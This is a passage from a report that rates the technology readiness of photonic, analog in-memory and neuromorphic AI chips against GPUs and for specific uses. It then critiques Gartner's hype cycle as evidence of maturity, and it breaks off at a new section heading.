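*Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) gives the most careful ratings. It reviews memristors, which are memory cells that store a number as an electrical resistance, and their use with event cameras, which register only changes in a scene. It rates fabricated memristor arrays at TRL 4–5 for vision with an event camera, and memristors for in-memory computing in general at TRL 6–7. It also rates two digital neuromorphic chips, Intel's Loihi 2 and SynSense's Speck, at TRL 6–7.

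The review mainly classifies each claim as demonstrated on real hardware, simulated, or projected, and uses TRLs only as a secondary measure. Of 16 research topics, 6 had a hardware demonstration, 3 had a simulation and 7 had only a projection. If one paper shows that a memristor array works and another shows that an event camera works, the combination counts as projected, because nobody has connected the two. An assessor could usefully apply this rule to any new chip.

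*Photonic Computing Hardware*, an entry on the website of the foresight firm Envisioning, gives a much weaker rating. It puts the technology at TRL 4 but names no chip or test. It also doesn't tie the rating to the possible use it describes, spotting defects on fast assembly lines, so a reader can't tell what would raise the rating to 5. The entry mentions early commercial deployments, which would be odd for a technology still being tested in the laboratory.

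The same firm's *Neuromorphic Computing Platforms* gives a single TRL of 5 to two European machines that work quite differently. SpiNNaker simulates neurons on a million ordinary processor cores, while BrainScaleS builds them from analog circuits. *Neuromorphic Chip*, from the Austrian chamber of commerce (WKO), rates neuromorphic chips at 4, the same level the chamber gave quantum computing. The two neuromorphic ratings may not be independent, because Envisioning lists technology scanning for WKO among its projects.

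Other sources describe maturity in words. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes systems made entirely with CMOS as more mature than those that add new kinds of memory. Smolaks's *Emerging tech* (2025), an analysis for the data-centre research body Uptime Institute, found that people used neuromorphic chips only for prototypes and demonstrations. NeuroSYNC's *Written Evidence Submitted by the UK Multidisciplinary Centre for Neuromorphic Computing*, submitted to Parliament in May 2026, lists several commercial processors. Both can be right, since a company can sell chips to customers who only experiment with them. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites photonic computing's place on a Gartner hype cycle as a sign of progress, but a hype cycle tracks expectations, so it can't support a TRL.

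### Photonic processors

In April 2025, the companies Lightmatter and Lightelligence published papers on their photonic processors in *Nature*. Lightmatter's processor combines six chips in one package. Four photonic cores, each with a 128 × 128 table of weights, do the multiplication, and electronic chips control them and handle the other steps. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the processor ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (an early language model) and a program that plays Atari games, all without changes to the models. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also lists NanoGPT, a small text generator, run on a dataset of Shakespeare's writing.

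These are complete neural networks, so they are much better evidence than the isolated multiplications that most earlier optical chips performed, but they are tiny by 2026 standards. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the processor kept 97.8% of the accuracy of a 32-bit digital computer when a version of ResNet sorted small pictures into ten classes. Liu and colleagues work for Lightelligence, a competitor of the processor's maker, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its performance. But the figure makes the loss look smaller than it is. If the digital computer classified 95% of pictures correctly, the photonic one would classify about 93% correctly, making about 7 errors per 100 pictures instead of 5.

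To get this close, Lightmatter had to work around the limited precision of analog signals. Its engineers divide the numbers in a model into blocks and give each block its own scale, so that a block of very small weights doesn't round to zero. They also amplify the analog result before a converter turns it into a digital number. Suppose the converter can only output whole numbers and the true result is 0.3. Without amplification, it would output 0. If the circuit first multiplies the signal by 8, the converter receives 2.4 and outputs 2, and dividing by 8 gives 0.25. But the largest amplified signals may exceed the converter's range, so engineers have to choose the amplification carefully.

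The efficiency figures depend heavily on which power is counted. The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second (TOPS) using 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of optical power, which is only 2% of the total. That is 41 TOPS per watt of optical power, but 0.82 TOPS per watt of total power. A slide from DARPA (2025) shows a similar gap in latency, with picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for the optical part and milliseconds for the electronics around it. Lightmatter gives 200 picoseconds for one optical multiplication, so the photonic core could do five million of them in a millisecond.

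The total is the figure to compare with a GPU. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, list peak figures for several new chips and for Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022. The last row below adds Lightmatter's processor:

| Chip | Kind | Peak speed (TOPS) | Power (W) | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | GPU | 3,958 | 700 | 5.65 |
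| Loihi 2 | Digital neuromorphic | 33.9 | 2.26 | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital neuromorphic | 4.6 | 0.72 | 6.4 |
| IBM HERMES, high precision | Analog in-memory | 16.1 | 6.49 | 2.48 |
| IBM HERMES, low precision | Analog in-memory | 63.1 | 6.49 | 9.76 |
| Lightmatter processor | Photonic | 65.5 | 79.6 | 0.82 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The H100 figure is Nvidia's peak for 8-bit arithmetic on models in which half the weights are zero, while Lightmatter uses a 16-bit format. For ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's peak is about a quarter as high, or 1.4 TOPS per watt, which is still well above Lightmatter's 0.82. Newer GPUs do better. Lightmatter shows a rack of eight servers, each with room for eight processors. A full rack would reach about 4,200 TOPS, roughly the table's figure for a single H100.

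Two of Lightmatter's pages also give different figures for the number of photonic components, one a million and the other more than 200,000. The company calls the processor "a fully operational system", but it ran the published tests itself. Physics World's report on the *Nature* paper repeated the company's figures for speed and power.

A TRL of 5 seems fair for data-centre inference, because the processor is a packaged system with real memory, converters and software, and it runs complete models. A rating of 6 would need evidence that it can run a language model of the size customers now use, under realistic load.

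Lightelligence's processor, PACE, shows even more clearly why the rated use matters. It has a 64 × 64 photonic core with more than 16,000 components, packaged with an electronic control chip. Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 7.61 bits, enough to distinguish about 195 levels, and a delay of 3 nanoseconds per multiplication. An older company page, Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, gives a purely optical delay of 150 picoseconds for a version with over 12,000 components. If the newer core is about as fast, light spends about a twentieth of the 3 nanoseconds in the core.

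In its main demonstration, PACE solved Ising problems rather than running a neural network. In an Ising problem, a computer must find the best on-off setting for many linked switches. Engineers can express some scheduling and routing problems this way. The method repeats one multiplication many times, and a little noise can help the search escape a poor solution. Liu and colleagues report that PACE was about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs.

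That result comes from a task that suits the chip unusually well. Each step must wait for the previous one, so a short delay matters more than total capacity. A 64 × 64 table also leaves a GPU almost idle, because starting a job on a GPU can take longer than doing the 4,096 multiplications. Completing those multiplications and the accompanying additions every 3 nanoseconds comes to only 2.7 TOPS. The experiment supports a respectable rating for small optimisation problems where delay is critical, but for AI inference it only shows that the core can multiply accurately enough for some models.

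### Why optical links are ahead of optical computing

Light already carries data in AI data centres. In *Silicon Photronics for Low Energy Computing*, evidence to the same parliamentary inquiry, Penty, a Cambridge professor of photonics, describes optical links between servers and switches as an existing technology and says electrical wires can't handle the highest data rates. Strain, Hurtado and colleagues, in *Written Evidence Submitted by the Institute of Photonics, University of Strathclyde*, also describe silicon photonics as widely deployed in communications, but say that photonic AI hardware has to move beyond isolated demonstrations. *Under the Microscope Inquiry Response*, from the University of Southampton, calls silicon photonics already a commercial success in data centres.

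Photonic links and processors share many components, including lasers, waveguides and detectors. But a link's task is easier, because it only has to deliver bits unchanged. The receiver needs to distinguish two levels of light, or four in some common formats, and standard codes can correct occasional errors. A photonic multiplier with 8-bit precision has to distinguish 256 levels, and small errors in the light make the answer slightly wrong.

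Conversion between light and electricity also affects optical links and photonic processors differently. A link needs one conversion at each end, and over a long enough distance it still outperforms a wire. A photonic processor with an N × N table of weights must convert N inputs and N outputs for every N² multiplications. That is 2/N conversions per multiplication, or one for every 64 multiplications when N is 128. A larger table needs fewer conversions per multiplication, but the light passes through more components and loses more strength.

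This calculation assumes that the weights stay in place. Lightmatter's four cores hold 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 weights at a time. To run a model with 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards, they would have to load new weights almost 46,000 times to process one word. Serving many users together helps, because the cores can apply each set of weights to all the users' inputs before loading the next set. But the weights still have to come from electronic memory. *AI-on-Chip Systems* points out that nobody sells optical memory with comparable density and durability.

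Language models add a further difficulty because both tables multiplied in attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, depend on the input. Each new table needs up to N² more conversions, which removes most of the savings unless the processor can reuse the table for many inputs. *What is next for LLMs?* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits for multiplying two input-dependent tables as an active area of research, and nonlinear functions as a major unsolved problem.

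Density also matters. Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Photonic-Electronic Integrated Circuits for High-Performance Computing and AI Accelerators* that optical components are typically micrometres across, much larger than modern transistors. A transceiver, the device at each end of an optical link, can be a good product with a few dozen components, but a useful processor may need hundreds of thousands or millions, all holding their settings as the temperature changes. Lightmatter had to give each photonic element its own control circuit.

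A rating for "photonics" therefore means very little. Even devices that only carry or redirect light differ in maturity, as these estimates based on the published evidence suggest:

| Photonic hardware | Estimated TRL | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre links between servers and switches | 9 | Data centres use them routinely |
| Switches that redirect light with tiny moving parts | 9 | Google has announced that it uses optical switching in its data centres |
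| Faster silicon switches placed close to individual GPUs | 4 | Laboratories have shown switches with about 250 inputs and outputs |
| Processors for data-centre inference | 5 | Lightmatter's prototype has run complete but small models |

Optical links that run right up to a processor are newer than the fibre links in the first row and would need their own rating. Lightmatter sells this technology under the name Passage. The company presents its photonic processor as a glimpse of what may come and says the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. A policymaker who hears that photonics companies are winning large orders should first ask whether those orders are for links or processors.

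### Analog in-memory chips

Analog chips that calculate with electrical current have much the same conversion problem as photonic ones. The clearest example of a complete chip is IBM's HERMES. It has 64 cores and stores weights in phase-change memory, which uses a material whose resistance changes when heat switches it between ordered and disordered states. IBM made the chip with a 14-nanometre process, several generations behind the H100's.

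HERMES has two ways of reading its memory. The more precise one takes four steps and reaches 2.48 TOPS per watt, less than half the H100's peak in the table. The faster one reaches 9.76 but gives less exact answers. A company that advertised only the second figure could claim a 70% advantage over the H100. Katti and colleagues list no model accuracies for HERMES, so their table doesn't show how much the lower precision would matter in practice. They call HERMES a research chip and see variation between its memory cells as one of the main obstacles.

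The converters cause much of the trouble. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* gives the example of an array with 256 rows and memory cells that can each store 32 levels, or 5 bits. When the currents from 256 cells add up on one wire, the total can take about 32 × 256 = 8,192 values, so reading it exactly takes a 13-bit converter. When noise limits precision, each extra bit roughly quadruples the converter's power, so a 13-bit converter would need about 4⁵, or roughly 1,000, times as much power as an 8-bit one. Engineers usually accept a less exact reading and adapt the model to tolerate it. In a design called Quarry, reducing the converters from 7 bits to 3 lowered energy use by a factor of about 32 and lost less than 0.24% of accuracy.

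Converters and other supporting circuits also limit how much a better memory cell can help. In ISAAC, an accelerator design that researchers often use as a reference, these circuits use about half the energy of each section of the chip, so even memory that used no energy would only double the section's efficiency. In other estimates, the supporting circuits use about 90% of the energy, which would limit the efficiency gain to about 11%. A developer who measures only the memory array could therefore accurately report a large saving that nearly disappears in the finished chip.

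Laboratory arrays are much smaller than HERMES. One uses hafnium oxide, a material already common in chip factories, and has 8,192 memory cells (128 × 64), of which 99.8% work. At the same rate, a model with a billion weights and one cell per weight would have two million faulty cells. Designers can train a model to work around known faults, but more cells may fail during use.

Another array, with 128 × 8 cells that also sense light, recognised objects and movements with 91% to 96% accuracy. Its developers reported that it used one-twentieth as much energy as a GPU. The memristor review points out that the comparison isn't controlled, because the array ran a single layer while the GPU ran a deeper network. A fair test would have each device run the simplest model that reaches the same accuracy. A small digital chip would also be a better comparison than a GPU, which draws a lot of power even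 for an easy task.

Such problems are common. The review looked for eight measurements in each of ten studies that combine memristors with event-based vision, and 50 of the 80 entries were missing. None of the ten studies reported the power use of a complete system. A reported power saving of 75–79% came from a circuit simulation, so the review puts that design at TRL 3.

Training is harder for these chips because rewriting the memory wears it out. Most memristors in the review survive between a million and a billion writes. If a training run takes 500,000 steps and every step rewrites every weight once, a cell that survives a million writes would last two runs. Weebit Nano's memristor memory, the first commercial one to pass automotive stress tests, is qualified for only 100,000 writes and would reach that limit a fifth of the way through the first run. Engineers can reduce the number of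 writes by collecting several changes in digital memory before updating the cells, but that adds back some of the data movement that in-memory computing is meant to avoid.

Ease of manufacturing also depends on the cells' material. Factories add these memory cells after making the transistors, and temperatures above about 400 °C would damage the finished circuits. Hafnium oxide cells can be made below that limit and add little to a foundry's costs. Perovskites and other unusual materials need equipment that standard factories don't have. In 2021, the Department of Energy's *Workshop on Manufacturing and Integration Challenges for Analog and Neuromorphic Computing* identified temperature limits, contamination and the order of manufacturing steps as barriers.

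### Neuromorphic chips

The most mature neuromorphic chips are digital. They imitate neurons and spikes with ordinary transistors and memory, so a commercial foundry can make them without new materials. In 2021, Intel released Loihi 2, which can simulate a million neurons. In 2024, Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in Hala Point, a machine for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. According to Smolaks, Hala Point supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections and uses 2.6 kW.

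A large language model can also have 128 billion weights, but the number of connections measures only how large a network the machine can hold, not how well the network would work. Loihi 2's efficiency of 15 TOPS per watt also needs care, because its row in the table appears to be calculated from Intel's headline numbers rather than measured on one chip running a model. Dividing Hala Point's 2,600 W by its 1,152 chips gives 2.26 W, exactly the chip power in the table, and multiplying that by 15 gives exactly the listed speed.

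Better evidence comes from small tasks. NeuroSYNC reports that Loihi chips used 100 to 1,000 times less energy per result on tasks such as recognising spoken keywords and searching networks, but doesn't name the conventional chips in the comparison. Such gains are plausible when most of the input is inactive. In an event camera, fewer than 5% of pixels typically register a change in any millisecond. A chip that works only on those pixels could avoid 95% of the operations, a 20-fold reduction before any other advantage. Researchers have also used a Loihi chip to control a small flying drone from camera input, which tests the chip together with the system around it.

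Training a language model offers much less of this advantage, because most of the work is dense multiplication, in which few numbers can be skipped. NeuroSYNC says that neuromorphic chips don't yet have an energy advantage there, although its role includes promoting the field. Programming is another obstacle. Katti and colleagues describe spiking networks as hard to train, and most neuromorphic chips run networks that engineers have already trained on GPUs. Neuromorphic hardware also has no equivalent of CUDA, the software platform that makes Nvidia's chips easy to program.

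The number of chips would also be a problem. If the peak figures are taken at face value, matching one H100 would take about 117 Loihi 2 chips. Matching a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take nearly 1.2 million, or about a thousand Hala Points. On paper, this system would use less than 40% of the H100 cluster's power, but someone would have to make, connect and program all those chips.

SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden, simulates neurons in software on many small processor cores. A spin-off company, SpiNNcloud, sells it and in 2025 announced a successor chip, with Leipzig University among the first customers. The company claimed that in some applications its design produces 78 times as many tokens (pieces of text) per watt as current GPUs. SpiNNaker2's peak efficiency is only 13% higher than the H100's, according to figures from Katti and colleagues. The new chip may be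 more efficient, but most of a 78-fold gain would have to come from skipping work that a GPU does anyway. Anyone assessing the claim should ask which model produced the tokens and whether its answers were as good as those from the GPU.

Companies have made the most progress with small devices. BrainChip, an Australian company, began taking orders for boards with its Akida processor in 2022. SynSense's Speck puts an event camera and a neuromorphic processor with about 327,000 neurons on one chip. It recognises hand gestures with about 95% accuracy on a standard test and responds to each event in under a millisecond. Speck is similar to the camera example in the earlier sections.

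Analog neuromorphic chips are less mature than digital ones. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has 512 neurons, and researchers have used it remotely since 2022. Smolaks gives its power consumption as 1 W, while Katti and colleagues give 5.6 W. They may be counting different amounts of supporting electronics, which can use more power than the neurons in a chip this small.

IBM's NorthPole, the brain-inspired chip with the strongest results on language models, doesn't use spikes. Smolaks reports that it ran a small language model faster and more efficiently than an H100, although IBM made it with an older process. IBM has built a server with four NorthPole chips, which would support a TRL of about 6 for serving small models in a data centre. As of October 2025, IBM had no plans to sell it. An earlier IBM chip, TrueNorth, reached more than 40 organisations, but interest from researchers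 didn't turn it into a lasting product, and it is now at the end of its life.

China has a comparable programme. Zhejiang University announced its Darwin Monkey machine in August 2025. The machine has more than 2 billion neurons, uses about 2 kW, and has run models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in demonstrations. An assessor can't tell whether it is ahead of NorthPole or far behind without knowing the models' size, speed and accuracy.

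Buyers' commitments can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI agreed to buy $51 million of hardware from Rain AI, a neuromorphic start-up that OpenAI's chief executive had backed. Rain AI couldn't raise the $150 million it needed, and the hardware never appeared. The agreement was not evidence that the chip worked, though it might have scored well on MITRE's scale for buyers.

### Ratings for edge inference and frontier training

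The ratings below are original judgements based on published evidence as of December 2026. No agency or company has endorsed them, and they were made without interviewing the engineers or examining their test files, both of which GAO would expect. They follow the criteria given earlier for a battery-powered camera and a training cluster. The MRL applies to the hardware as its developers have built it so far.

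| System | TRL, edge inference | TRL, frontier training | MRL | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter processor | 4 | 2 | 4–6 | Runs complete models, but uses about 80 W and has no published yield |
| Lightelligence PACE | 4 | 2 | 4–5 | Multiplies accurately, but its main test was optimisation |
| IBM HERMES | 4–5 | 2 | 4–5 | A complete research chip whose memory cells vary |
| Hafnium oxide array (128 × 64) | 4 | 2 | 3–4 | A laboratory array with 8,192 cells |
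| Light-sensing memristor array (128 × 8) | 4 | 1 | 3 | A laboratory array with one layer and an unfair GPU comparison |
| Loihi 2 and Hala Point | 6 | 3 | 6–7 | Over 1,000 chips work in one machine, but Intel sells no product |
| SpiNNaker2 | 5–6 | 3 | 7–8 | On sale, mainly for large research machines |
| BrainChip Akida | 7–8 | 1 | 7–8 | On sale since 2022, with little public evidence of routine use |
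| SynSense Speck | 8 | 1 | 8 | A shipping product with good results on a standard test |

Lightmatter's processor rates lower for edge use than the 5 it gets for data-centre inference, because no battery-powered camera could supply 80 W for long. The company designed it for servers. A factory machine with mains power would be a more reasonable edge use, but the assessor would still want to see the processor cope with heat and vibration.

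The memristor review gives Speck a 6–7, the same as Loihi 2. Speck seems to deserve a higher rating because its maker ships a finished product, while Loihi 2 is a research chip. But sales alone don't justify a 9, because iNEMI's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* requires successful operational experience. If BrainChip or SynSense published a year of field results from a customer's cameras, their chips could reach 9 for that use.

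SpiNNaker2 has a higher MRL than its edge TRL would normally allow, because the MRL reflects the large machines its makers have built for simulating the brain. They have done less to prove the chip in small devices, which the edge TRL covers.

Most of the analog and photonic systems get a 2 for frontier training because researchers have proposed ways to train on such hardware, but nobody seems to have shown that the errors in these chips would be small enough for a large model. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small photonic network on the chip itself. That experiment might deserve a 4 for training small networks, but it doesn't raise Lightmatter's rating because it used a different design.

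Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 get a 3, which is generous. Both chips are digital, so they avoid analog errors, and both can adjust a network's connections while it runs. But developers don't train frontier models by using local learning rules on a spiking network. To get a 4, one of these chips would have to train a small transformer and match the result of a GPU. Akida and Speck get a 1 because nobody has seriously proposed training frontier models on chips made for sensors.

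The MRLs are the least certain part of the table. None of the companies has published its yield, and any of them could have a well-run pilot line that outsiders don't know about. Lightmatter's range is the widest because commercial foundries can make its electronics, but attaching the optical parts might still depend on skilled technicians. A photograph of a rack with room for 64 processors doesn't reveal the company's packaging yield.

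## Reading the Gartner hype cycle

Chip companies rarely publish the yields and test files that a readiness assessment needs, so investors and journalists often judge a technology by signs that are easier to find. A popular one is the hype cycle, a curve of public expectations about a technology over time, which the research and advisory company Gartner has published since 1995. In *How photonic computing can move from promise to commercialization*, Ben-Shlomi (2025), who runs the photonic computing company LightSolver, calls the technology's appearance on a 2025 hype cycle "a key indicator" that industry leaders and investors are taking it up. Investors may well be interested, but a technology can climb the first part of Gartner's curve because people are talking about it, while its TRL goes up only when engineers demonstrate something.

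### The curve and its phases

The technology writer David Gerard traces the hype cycle to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick's graph showed publicity for an innovation peaking well before the innovation became useful to a company's IT department. He hadn't measured this, and he didn't assume that every technology would recover after the peak. Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, adapted his graph for a report in 1995.

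Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explain the method in detail. Their vertical axis is visibility and their horizontal axis is maturity. A more recent description, in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Deep Technologies, 2024* (2024), calls the vertical axis expectations and the horizontal one the proven value of an innovation over time. Neither version gives units. The curve has five phases:

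| Phase | Products and users | Publicity and money |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger (formerly technology trigger) | Laboratory prototypes, usually with nothing to buy | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts attention and perhaps some early funding |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Expensive first products that need a lot of customisation | Press coverage spreads, start-ups multiply, and some early investors sell |
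| Trough of disillusionment | Trials continue and products improve, but few organisations adopt them | Bad press gives way to silence, and companies merge or fail |
| Slope of enlightenment | Second- and third-generation products, with adoption rising from under 5% | The surviving companies raise money for marketing |
| Plateau of productivity | About 30% of the target audience has adopted the technology or is doing so | Publicity fades as the technology becomes ordinary |

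The curve rises twice, and its height means something different each time. Linden and Fenn attribute the first rise mainly to media speculation and the second mainly to better performance and growing adoption. A technology halfway up the first rise may have no usable product, while one at the same height on the second may have thousands of customers.

Gartner also labels each technology with its expected time to reach the plateau, from less than two years to more than ten. It labels those it expects to fail or lose to a competitor "obsolete before plateau". Linden and Fenn expected a normal technology to take five to eight years to pass through the whole cycle, a "fast-track" one two to four, and a "long-fuse" one a decade or two. In its 2024 description, Gartner says three to five years is common.

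The plateau is a poor milestone for AI governance. If 20 companies trained frontier models, photonic training chips would reach the plateau when about six of the companies had adopted or were adopting them. A regulator would need to know about the first company, which could be years ahead of the sixth. The target audience may also change. Linden and Fenn note that some technologies end up serving only a niche, so a chip might reach its plateau among makers of smart cameras without being used in a training cluster.

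### How analysts place a technology

Gartner's analysts decide a technology's position on the curve by consensus, after weighing its hype and maturity. In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, Gartner analyst Mark Raskino lists stock market activity, press mentions and clients' enquiries among the inputs. Gartner also uses surveys and conversations with technology suppliers.

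Linden and Fenn say that early in a technology's life, its position depends more on hype than on perceived maturity, because so much about it is still uncertain. Evidence of performance and adoption matters more later. The horizontal position therefore gives the least information about maturity, independent of hype, for the least mature hardware, where policymakers most need help.

The curve's fixed shape also limits what a hype cycle can show. An analyst chooses only how far along the curve a technology has moved, and that choice sets both its maturity and its visibility. The analyst therefore cannot accurately place an immature technology that never attracted attention, or one that matured without a slump. An ordinary graph with two axes would allow any combination, such as high maturity and low visibility.

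One technology can also have several positions at once. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope of enlightenment for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. A position, like a readiness rating, applies to a particular use, so "Gartner puts it in the trough" is incomplete without the chart and the use.

Each year's chart may also influence the next, because suppliers that appear on a chart announce this to the press, and the coverage adds to the visibility that analysts consider the following year. Q.ANT, a German maker of photonic processors, has a web page about its inclusion as a "sample vendor" in three of Gartner's 2025 reports. The page also carries Gartner's notice that it doesn't endorse the vendors it lists, and that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact.

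### Where Gartner has put new computing hardware

Quantum computing has the longest record. Linden and Fenn used it in 2003 as an example of a technology whose complexity would slow it down, because it depended on advances in basic science. SmartData Collective (2012) reports that Gartner's chart for that year still had it at the technology trigger, the start of the curve, and more than ten years from the plateau.

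As of December 2026, more than 14 years after that chart, quantum computing hasn't reached mainstream use, so the label was correct. But "more than ten years" was easy to get right, because it would be wrong only if the technology arrived within ten years, and it covers a wait of 11 years as well as one of 50. The 2003 description was slightly riskier, because if the one or two decades that Linden and Fenn gave long-fuse technologies had started then, quantum computing should have reached the plateau by 2023.

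The 2012 labels for big data and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections) are harder to score, because both terms are too broad to say exactly when 30% of the target audience had adopted them. Gartner gave big data two to five years, and many large companies did adopt big-data tools in that time. It gave the Internet of Things more than ten years, which looks too cautious, since connected devices were common in homes and factories well before 2022.

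Gartner's 2024 chart for computing hardware classed photonic computing as embryonic and more than ten years from the plateau, which means after 2034, according to Electro Optics' *Gartner's Hype Cycle report suggests photonic computing is gaining traction*. The same chart called it "transformational", a word Q.ANT quotes in its publicity. That word describes the size of the possible effect rather than its timing, so it is compatible with the long wait, but a company has an obvious reason to prefer it.

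Q.ANT reports that in 2025 photonic computing appeared on hype cycle charts for computing hardware, deep technologies and data-centre infrastructure. Ben-Shlomi cites the data-centre chart. Readers can infer little from photonic computing's inclusion on it, because a technology can be on a hype cycle at any stage, including just before it fails.

Neuromorphic computing was further along by 2024, when Gartner placed it in the trough of disillusionment on its AI chart. None of the three kinds of hardware appears in the public summary of Gartner's 2025 chart for emerging technologies. This is Gartner's best-known chart, and the 2025 edition focuses on subjects such as AI agents and humanoid robots. Gartner (2025) says it selects the chart's entries from about 2,000 technologies and frameworks it profiles each year, so a technology may be missing because the editors preferred other subjects.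 Gartner sells the full charts to clients, and its 2026 placements of these three technologies don't seem to be public.

### How well the curve has held up

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal), they compared Gartner's account with the number of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and proposed an explicit mathematical model of the curve, so that analysts could calculate a technology's position on it from data.

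*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) also found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports, but it used the same 46 technologies and three test cases, so the two papers amount to one test. The sample is also a hard test for Gartner because energy technologies develop slowly, and seven years of charts can't show whether a technology completes a cycle lasting ten or twenty. Counts of articles and searches test the vertical axis but provide little evidence about the years to plateau. The papers' criticism of Gartner's method is more convincing, because without a stated formula an outsider can't reproduce a placement or prove it wrong.

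Gartner doesn't appear to have adopted such a formula. Fifteen years after the first paper, Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* (2025) and again called for a mathematical version tested against data. They found flaws in how Gartner gathers information and thought the curve oversimplified complex events, though they also saw some benefits.

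In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviews two decades of Gartner's emerging-technology charts. He describes mixed outcomes for the technologies on the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming became so common that people no longer remark on it. Emergent computing disappeared from public discussion. Speech recognition looked almost finished but needed decades more. His firm, Icon Ventures, says that Gartner's predictions held up "not that well".

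Mullany concluded that the typical technology doesn't follow the curve. In a passage that Gerard quotes, Mullany suggests that people believe it does partly because they remember the technologies that survived. Almost every successful product had a bad year at some point, and people later identify that year as its trough. Failed products had bad years too, but few people go back to count them. Mullany invests in start-ups, and his review was informal rather than a controlled study, but it covers far more of the technologies that interest AI policymakers than the energy papers do.

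Some technologies joined the chart late, and others disappeared from later editions without explanation. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, and so never had a recorded peak or trough. Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle* cites a 2024 estimate by *The Economist* that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough don't rise again. By that estimate, a company that describes a slump as a normal stage before success is leaving out the more common outcome.

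Gerard unfairly presents "obsolete before plateau" as a concession Gartner made in a 2018 report. The label was already in use in 2012, and Linden and Fenn had discussed "extinct" technologies in 2003. They also described "phoenix" technologies, which repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disappointment; "ghosts", which work but attract too few users; and fast-track technologies such as text messaging, which skip the peak and the trough. With so many exceptions, almost no technology's history could count as evidence against the model.

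Even the exceptions were hard to apply. Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among the ghosts, but it later became an ordinary way to watch television. They called AI a phoenix and cited it as an example of public fascination far exceeding real capabilities. This was reasonable in 2003, but it didn't help readers predict when the pattern would end.

Gartner has one well-known success, a 1999 chart for online business. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, which reproduces Gartner's own account, credits the chart with predicting the dot-com crash. The prediction was about expectations, which the curve is designed to track. But Gartner publishes more than 100 charts a year, so one correct prediction is weak evidence of the method's accuracy unless we also know how many were wrong.

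Defenders can reply that the curve was never meant to be a precise forecast. *A model for picking technology winners?*, a review of a book by Fenn and Raskino, describes it as a framework for communicating with clients. Linden and Fenn themselves called it an educational tool and recommended other methods, such as scorecards, for deciding which technologies to pursue. They thought it most useful for explaining to managers why their company's technology planners disagreed with the press. This is a good defence of the curve's shape but a weaker one of the years to plateau, which are forecasts and which Gartner's readers understandably treat as forecasts.

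### When expectations and readiness point in opposite directions

Suppose a city wants to buy battery-powered cameras that recognise gestures at pedestrian crossings, and an official consults Gartner's 2024 charts to choose between neuromorphic and photonic chips. Expectations for neuromorphic computing had collapsed, while photonic computing was new and supposedly transformational. The TRLs estimated in the previous section suggest the opposite choice:

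| | Neuromorphic | Photonic |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner's position in 2024 | Trough of disillusionment | Embryonic, more than ten years from the plateau |
| TRL for a battery-powered camera | 8 (SynSense Speck) | 4 (Lightmatter processor) |
| TRL for frontier training | 1 (Speck) to 3 (Loihi 2) | 2 (Lightmatter processor) |

For the camera, the official should follow the TRLs. Speck is a shipping product that recognises gestures, and no such camera could power Lightmatter's processor. Gartner's label covers a whole family of chips, most of them research machines, so people can be disappointed with the family even if one product is good. Linden and Fenn had already observed that slow-moving technologies can find workable uses in a niche while the technology as a whole remains in the trough.

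The conflict is mainly on the vertical axis, which shows expectations. The trough is to the right of the trigger on the horizontal axis, so Gartner also placed neuromorphic computing as the more mature of the two. The official mistook falling expectations for falling readiness. The two positions also come from different charts, so any fine comparison between them is doubtful.

A regulator who cares about frontier training would instead conclude from the same table that neither family is close to ready, and that Speck's score of 8 is irrelevant. Low expectations for neuromorphic chips happen to fit this use better, but the missing training results are more reliable evidence of that than the curve is.

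### Press coverage, funding and slumps

In the hype cycle, publicity and investment often peak while a technology is still immature. According to Linden and Fenn, hardly anyone has adopted the technology at the peak, and any products perform poorly. An assessor should therefore ask for test reports when a chip company offers a large funding round or a magazine cover as proof of readiness.

Investment in photonics, like large orders, may be going to optical links rather than processors. Ben-Shlomi says some companies have switched to links because processors are so hard to scale up.

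A funding slump can stop a sound technology as well as a bad one. In the trough, many suppliers merge or close, including some whose trials are going well. Hardware companies are particularly vulnerable because most of their spending comes late. In most of the Boeing projects, reaching TRL 6 took less than a tenth of the total spending. If the same were true of a chip company that had spent $50 million to reach TRL 6, it would still need more than $450 million, possibly just as investors were losing interest.

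A slump doesn't undo a demonstration, so it doesn't by itself justify lowering a TRL. But the next level will probably come later, or never, if the engineers leave and the company sells its test equipment. New funding can pay for the next test, but the rating should stay the same until the chip passes.

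## Checking a published rating before relying on it

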